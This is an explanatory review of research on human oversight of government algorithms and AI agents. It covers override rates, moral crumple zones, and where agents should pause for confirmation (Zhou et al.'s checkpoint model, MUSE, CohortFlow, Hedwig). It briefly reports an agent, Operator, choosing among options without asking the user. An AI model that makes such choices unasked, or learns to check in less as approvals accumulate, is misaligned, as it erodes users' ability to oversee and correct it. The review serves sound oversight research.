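The Swedish caseworkers are a useful comparison because they did almost the same job as the Polish clerks. Most of them mainly decided who should receive support, and the rules gave them clear discretion over many of these decisions. They overrode only 9% of recommendations to search independently but 54% of those to join a programme. Some of the 54% may be cases where the caseworker followed the recommendation but the programme never started, since Rambjer had to infer many assignments from whether a programme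 began within three months. Even so, the 54% rate suggests that job-centre staff are not naturally unwilling to contradict a computer.

### Whether human oversight can protect a bad system

Ben Green is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. Green also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the mistakes. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before opening the plan to public review.

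Poland fits this argument well. The ministry could describe its system as advice that clerks were free to reject, although they almost never did. Institutions outside the job centres eventually ended the system. Panoptykon, a digital-rights group, obtained the scoring rules after a legal dispute, the audit office criticised the results, and the Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. The Court's objection concerned who had authorised the use of the data, so giving clerks more freedom to override the system would not have resolved it.

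In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how human operators can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public attention focused on human error, although automation had shaped what the operators could see and do.

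This is compatible with the payoff table, where following the system is the safe choice. Normally nobody questions a caseworker who accepts the system's recommendations, but after a scandal the employer may point out that the caseworker signed every one. Such rare and unpredictable punishment does little to encourage useful corrections, because the caseworker can't tell in advance which recommendation will cause a scandal.

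Fogliato and colleagues offer the main reply to the pessimists. At the hotline, discretion reduced the harm from a real fault and led to smaller disparities than the tool would have produced alone. They conclude that designers should strengthen people's ability to find and correct mistakes. Their result refutes any claim that human oversight of government algorithms never works, but it doesn't refute Green's proposal, which calls for evidence of how well oversight works before a system goes into use. The county got that evidence only after the fault had affected thousands of reports. The Swedish results strengthen the case for testing, since giving people discretion there looked sensible but made outcomes slightly worse.

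### Changing the terms of disagreement

An employer that wants more corrections could require a reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. If the imaginary caseworker lost 5 points for the paperwork either way, the threshold for overriding would fall from 81% to 75%. Disagreeing would no longer mean extra paperwork, but the unequal blame would remain. At two minutes each, reasons for all the agreements in Rambjer's data would have taken nearly 3,800 hours, and many caseworkers would soon have been pasting in the same sentence. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases would take less time. Written reasons are worth collecting, because in Sweden they showed which kinds of override to encourage.

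Auditing decisions where staff agreed with the system addresses the larger problem. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions and, as in Poland, its staff override about ten. If the manager reviews only the overrides, the other 990 decisions go unchecked and staff learn that agreeing is safe. If a tenth of the agreements were wrong, a reviewer who checked 50 at random without seeing the system's recommendation could find about five errors. If audits made the caseworker's penalty for wrongly following the system equal to the 60-point penalty for wrongly overriding it, the threshold for overriding would fall to 54%.

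Researchers have not tested this remedy in any of the workplaces described here. An auditor may be unable to tell which decisions were wrong. If a hotline worker dismisses a report, for example, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. Audits could also create a new moral crumple zone by punishing people for errors they had no time to catch. It would be fairer to use the results first to judge the working arrangement, and to blame individuals only when they had the information, time and authority to do better.

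The obvious response to the Polish clerks' complaint is to protect time for review. An office could exclude overridden cases from its daily targets, or set those targets on the assumption that some cases will need a proper review. The evidence that this would help is indirect. The clerks said they accepted results because they lacked time, and hotline staff who could examine the records did well, but neither study changed the time available and measured the effect. In the payoff table, extra time only reduces the burden of paperwork, so it would do little for a caseworker who mainly fears blame. It should help more where the worker needs time to find out whether the system is wrong.

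Clear authority means that staff know which decisions they may change, on what grounds, and who will answer for the result. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people who checked an AI's marking asked for a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities. The Swedish results suggest letting staff overrule the system freely when they know a relevant fact that it lacks, such as a job offer. When they have only a general feeling that the system has misjudged someone, it may be reasonable to ask for a second opinion, provided it comes quickly and asking does not count against them.

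A field study published in October 2026 shows how much of this an employer can achieve by changing the software. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides their usual teaching, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found this work repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

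In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students, and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors particularly liked the filter, which let them concentrate on interesting conversations, and the sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But they still doubted whether their interventions mattered, which is understandable because the instructions were updated only once in three months.

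The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. It therefore can't show that the changes gave anyone more practical control.

Nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave, so tutors gave contradictory comments and asked for a common standard. Better software could show them where they disagreed, but the teaching staff had to decide who was right and whether to act on the comments. The staff had not fed the comments directly to the assistant because they wanted to check their quality first. This was a sensible precaution for the students, but it left the tutors correcting a system that hardly changed.

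## Choosing when the system should ask

To interrupt an agent, the user has to be watching at the right moment and be willing to stop work in progress. Designers can remove both requirements by making the system pause on its own, preferably while a correction is still easy to make.

In the spreadsheet example, the agent wrongly merged two expense categories. It could have paused at four different times.

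| When the system pauses | What the owner sees | What a correction takes | What may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | One change at a time | A refusal | Changes the owner approves by reflex |
| After drafting a plan | "Merge similar categories" | A reworded line | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| At chosen points during the work | The new list of categories | Redoing the work since the last check | Mistakes the owner overlooks at the check |
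| At the end | The finished spreadsheet | Forty minutes of repairs | Anything the totals hide |

If the agent asks for confirmation just after the merge, the owner can see which categories it combined before any totals depend on the result. The plan is the easiest to correct, but an owner who reads "merge similar categories" there can't tell which categories the agent will combine.

### What developers do before, during and after a run

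For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four forms of oversight: control set in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review.

Developers can set some controls in advance, such as lists of things the agent must never delete and files that explain the project to it. Some developers spent a lot of time on these, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, partly because they relied on prompts and made little use of standing instructions.

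In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer often divides the task into small pieces that are easy to test. This takes effort, but developers do it to reduce reviewing and repairs later. They found it hard to know how much to spell out. One kept telling the agent to use Python even though that seemed obvious, but agents given too little detail misread goals and overlooked constraints.

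Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants rarely monitored agents live. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly glanced. Developers in the Cursor study watched much more closely, but most were new to the tool and researchers were observing them. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants used agents at least weekly and usually gave them small tasks that finished quickly. If they noticed trouble during a run, it was often from an indirect sign, such as the run taking unusually long. One participant had found that redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track, and would instead stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

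That left most of the work to later review. Developers found it slow to read code they hadn't written, and each time the agent fixed something, they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. If one review takes 20 minutes and the code needs three rounds of fixes, the developer reviews it four times and spends 80 minutes reading.

To cope, they trusted code that passed its tests, skimmed summaries, and tended to believe the agent when they didn't know the technology. Several also judged the finished work by the agent's plan. This is risky because the agent wrote the plan before it started, so the plan can't show whether the agent followed it.

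### Approving a plan

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, as noted earlier, but it is less certain that their changes help. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could change an AI agent's plan for an everyday task and step in while the agent carried it out. Their changes could improve a poor plan but sometimes made a good one worse. For most tasks, the results were most accurate when people were involved in the execution, probably because some mistakes appear only once the agent starts work. Neither kind of involvement made people significantly better at judging when to trust the agent. The researchers suggest that users may notice the risks only when the plan is fairly bad. If so, a well-written plan for the wrong task could easily get through.

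Discussing a plan may also reassure people more than it should. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, compared how much people trusted a language model's plans with how accurately they judged whether the plans were correct. Letting the model refine its plan seemed to increase trust without improving people's judgement. A developer who has spent an hour improving a plan with an agent could therefore feel surer of it without having found its main flaw.

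Showing people what a plan would do can help them understand it. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 35 people who planned kitchen tasks, such as clearing a table, for a two-armed robot. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a series of movements. The user can then watch the plan in a simulation, where mistakes do no damage, before the real robot moves.

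Each participant used three versions, all of which had the simulation. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one let people inspect and edit every movement.

| | No plan shown | Plan shown | Plan shown and editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of plan revisions | 3.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Task success | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Perceived autonomy (how much control people felt they had) rose from 3.15 with no plan to 3.50 with an editable one. But participants also found the editable plan more demanding, with an average task load of 37.9, compared with 29.9 when they could see the plan but not edit it. The increase in task load was statistically reliable only for clearing the table, the easiest task. One participant found editing unnecessary in that task because the robot already had the positions right.

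Schroder and colleagues conclude that seeing a plan is not enough and that people also need to work with it. Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the middle version did not differ reliably from either of the others in perceived autonomy. The editable plan increased both the control people felt and the control they exercised, but the study gives no good evidence that they corrected more of what needed correcting.

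### Where to put confirmation points

In *When Should Users Check?*, Jieyu Zhou and colleagues look for the points in a long task where a check saves the most time. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks: planning a trip, buying pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the end of the other four.

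Seven of the eight participants were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take over at any time, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to check. Checking everything was no better, and one participant would rather have done the task alone.

When something went wrong, people usually confirmed the error, diagnosed it, corrected it and had the agent redo the work. For example, an agent might book a hotel from 9 July although its log records a click on 4 July, a mismatch that Zhou and colleagues observed. The user compares the result with the request and sees that it is wrong. They check each step from the beginning until they reach the date, then tell the agent how to fix it. The agent redoes that step and everything after it while the user waits.

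All 40 attempts included the first stage, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. Participants failed to identify an error in five attempts. In three of those, all in *Overcooked*, they saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. In two invoice attempts, participants preferred to download the file and fix small errors by hand.

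#### The model

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes after step j. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σ Pₘ·[(m − i)·D + F + (j − m + 1)·R + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The inputs are:

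- C, the time the user takes to confirm the work at a check;
- D, the time the user takes to inspect one step while looking for a mistake;
- F, the time the user takes to explain the fix;
- R, the time the agent takes to redo one step;
- the agent's accuracy at each step, which determines P, the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right, and Pₘ, the chance that step m is the first wrong one.

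V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end, given the best choice of later checks. If the work is right, the user spends C and the agent continues from step j. If step m is the first mistake, the user inspects the steps up to m and explains the fix, and the agent redoes steps m through j. The redone steps can go wrong too, so the calculation continues from step m − 1. It leaves out the time for the first run because that is the same whatever the user checks.

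There is always a check after the last step. An algorithm works backwards from that check, finding the best next check from each earlier step. The full version lets times and accuracy vary between steps, so it places more checks around the steps where the agent is most likely to fail.

#### A ten-step example

Suppose an agent does ten steps and gets each one right 90% of the time. Each step takes the agent 10 seconds, confirming the work takes the user 10 seconds, and inspecting a step during diagnosis takes 3 seconds. These numbers are invented but close to those Zhou and colleagues used for image editing. The table gives the expected number of seconds added to the first run. It excludes the time for explaining fixes, which is the same for every schedule.

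| When the user checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 111 | 3 | 11 | 126 |
| After every two steps | 61 | 5 | 17 | 83 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 31 | 9 | 33 | 73 |
| Only at the end | 21 | 14 | 61 | 96 |

If the agent makes a mistake in step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With another check after step 5, it redoes only four. The added check cuts the total time, including 100 seconds for the first run, from 196 seconds to 173, or by about 12%. But confirming every step would take far more time than it saves in repairs.

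The best schedule depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. If the agent got 99% of steps right, checking only at the end would add about 18 seconds, and checking twice would add about 25. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent with 99% accuracy needed only one check, at the end, whereas one with 70% or less needed a check after nearly every step. A schedule designed for the agents of 2025 could therefore interrupt users of a better agent too often.

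#### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people, using a simulated agent so that everyone saw the same errors at the same speed. The tasks were shopping, image editing and *Overcooked*, and took 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every type of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end.

With the extra checks, tasks took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, a reduction of 13.54%. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the extra checks, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference. Most participants disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to consider. The ten-step example doesn't include this effect, so it slightly understates the benefit of checking during the task.

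Almost all the benefit came from catching early mistakes. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the error was near the beginning and by about 2% when it was in the middle. When the error was near the end, they added 4.5% to the time, because a late error left little work to redo.

The savings would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The timed comparisons appear to include only runs with an error, because each participant's single error-free run was additional to the main set. At the accuracy rates in the study, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks only slow those down. The agent in the study also never had to wait for an absent user, whereas one that pauses at step 5 while its user is at lunch may lose an hour.

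The model also assumes that people who check the work always judge it correctly. If they approve a mistake, every step up to that point counts as verified, and a later search for the error starts after the step where it happened. A confirmation point that people approve by reflex could therefore make the mistake harder to find. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not whether confirmation points helped people catch a larger share of errors.

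### Pausing where the stakes are high or the choice is personal

The formula counts only time, but some mistakes cannot be undone. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the possible harm. For routine browsing, a log and a later check may be enough, while payments, deletions and messages to others generally need a preview or explicit approval. It also recommends that agents use drafts and recycle bins where possible, so that users can still undo a mistake they missed when the agent paused.

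A system that asks only before risky actions can leave users out of decisions they care about. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) supervised web agents on sites designed to manipulate shoppers. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order, but it had already chosen among several acceptable options without asking, which frustrated people. One participant wanted to see the top three choices and pick one. If the agent accepts a manipulative default early on, the user is asked about the order only after that choice has been made.

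### Guided help in spreadsheets and design software

Some tools divide the work so finely that the user takes part in nearly every step. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with full automation. Twenty people used both kinds of assistant in Google Sheets and in Figma, a web and app design program that none of them had used before.

The automatic assistant tried to do the whole task from a written request. The guided assistant gave illustrated instructions and offered to automate simple steps, such as sorting a column. Before it automated a step, the user could correct the details it had taken from the request.

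| | Full automation | Guided help |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the spreadsheet task completed | 35.0% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the design task completed | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Trial-and-error attempts, all participants | 192 | 89 |

Most participants also felt more in control with guided help. One described full automation in Figma as "a gamble". In one case, the automatic assistant coloured an entire spreadsheet when the user wanted only the values above 40 in one column. About 75% of the trial-and-error attempts with the automatic assistant involved undoing its mistakes. With guided help, people mostly used such attempts to refine their work, and only 15% involved correcting the automation.

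The comparison gives little evidence of how much today's agents could finish alone. Khurana and colleagues built both assistants on GPT-4-era models, and the automatic one often failed when a request had several parts. They accepted these failures because commercial products at the time failed in similar ways. Their result therefore applies mainly to unreliable automation, which also calls for frequent checks under Zhou and colleagues' model.

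Six of the 20 participants still preferred full automation. Most were computer science professionals who wanted to save time and were comfortable fixing a rough draft. Guided help also requires the user to stay and do much of the work, a drawback the completion rates don't measure.

### Changing one step and keeping the rest

A pause is more useful if the user can fix what they find without starting again. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a second AI system that follows a data-analysis agent and groups its log into steps, which the user can read in summary or in detail. It flags suspicious steps while the agent is working. In their example, an agent preparing a sales forecast deletes every row with a missing value, including early sales records that could be useful. The user opens the warning and chooses "keep rows with partial history", and MUSE sends the agent an instruction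 about that step.

Fifteen people, in three groups of five, each did two tasks. One group used MUSE, one saw layered summaries with the same kind of warnings but no tools for acting on them, and one saw the agent's raw log.

| | Raw log | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 min | 19 min | 17 min |
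| Average number of warnings fixed | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Users were 35% faster with MUSE than with the raw log and 9% faster than with the summaries, but the second difference was not statistically reliable. The clearest advantage over the summaries was that users fixed more of the problems they were shown. If the averages are per person, MUSE users fixed on average 14 of their 36 warnings, and summary users fixed 4 of 39. Some warnings may not have needed a fix, but users mostly acted on those with an obvious remedy, such as testing a forecast more thoroughly, and often left those that required knowledge of the subject. More than half of all the warnings concerned unchecked assumptions about what the data meant, and an easier repair button does little to solve such problems.

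MUSE users were also the most confident in their results, although they succeeded no more often than the group with summaries. The redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested had a similar effect. A tool that makes checking feel easier may therefore lead users to stop checking too soon.

MUSE relies on the underlying agent to leave the other steps alone. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that works out which results a correction affects. The system helps researchers select patients for medical studies and stores each selection rule separately. If a researcher asks for patients with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure and then adds that they must be under 40, the system keeps the results for both diseases, checks ages and combines the three sets of results.

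The researchers tested it on 126 corrections and compared it with a version that reinterpreted the whole request each time. Corrections made after the first request had been processed took 17 seconds on average instead of 49, or 64.8% less time. Those made during processing took 39 seconds instead of 70, or 44.3% less. Accuracy on the individual rules was about the same, at 77.0% and 76.4%.

A local change can still be wrong for the request as a whole. If the system applied the age limit only to patients with high blood pressure, it would include older people with diabetes, even though each rule was correct on its own. CohortFlow combined the rules correctly in 85.7% of the 35 cases that the researchers could compare, and the restarting version did so in 94.3%. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

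CohortFlow also rarely asked for clarification when it should have. Eight corrections were deliberately ambiguous, and it asked about only one of them, while the restarting version asked about four. The language model in these tests was small, and the researchers wrote the corrections themselves instead of collecting them from clinicians. Even so, a fast correction is of little use if the system has misinterpreted it, so an ambiguous correction is a natural place for the system to pause and ask.

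### Systems that learn when to ask

People also differ in how often they want to be asked. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 developers who used coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers built Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts its check-ins to the developer's past decisions.

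Hedwig records which actions a developer approves, refuses or corrects. From this record and features such as the size of a change, it calculates a score for each new action. In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently when the score was above 0.90 and asked the developer first when the score was below 0.20. For scores in between, it went ahead and listed the action in a summary for later review. Fixed rules, such as never editing a certain folder, apply whatever the score. Developers can also withdraw trust from one kind of change without resetting everything else.

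The evaluation used invented developers. For a cautious developer, an AI judge decided that 4 of 11 actions needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, working from written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. Shukla and colleagues ran each setup only once and did no user study, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not that it helps people.

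A more basic problem with learning from approvals is that users don't always check what they approve. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A system that treats such approvals as evidence of trust will ask less often, so the user will have fewer chances to notice a mistake. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might reduce this problem, but nobody has tested whether it does. Zhou and colleagues' proposal to update an agent's estimated accuracy during use has a similar weakness, because unnoticed mistakes would count as successes.

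Finding out would take longer trials than researchers have run. The sessions that tested confirmation points, guided help, SHRIMP and MUSE lasted between about 15 and 72 minutes, too short for most people to develop habits with a new tool. Researchers also measured time, preference and finished tasks more often than the share of errors people caught. To test Hedwig better, they could follow developers for several weeks and plant a few harmless errors to see whether the developers still catch them as the agent asks less often.
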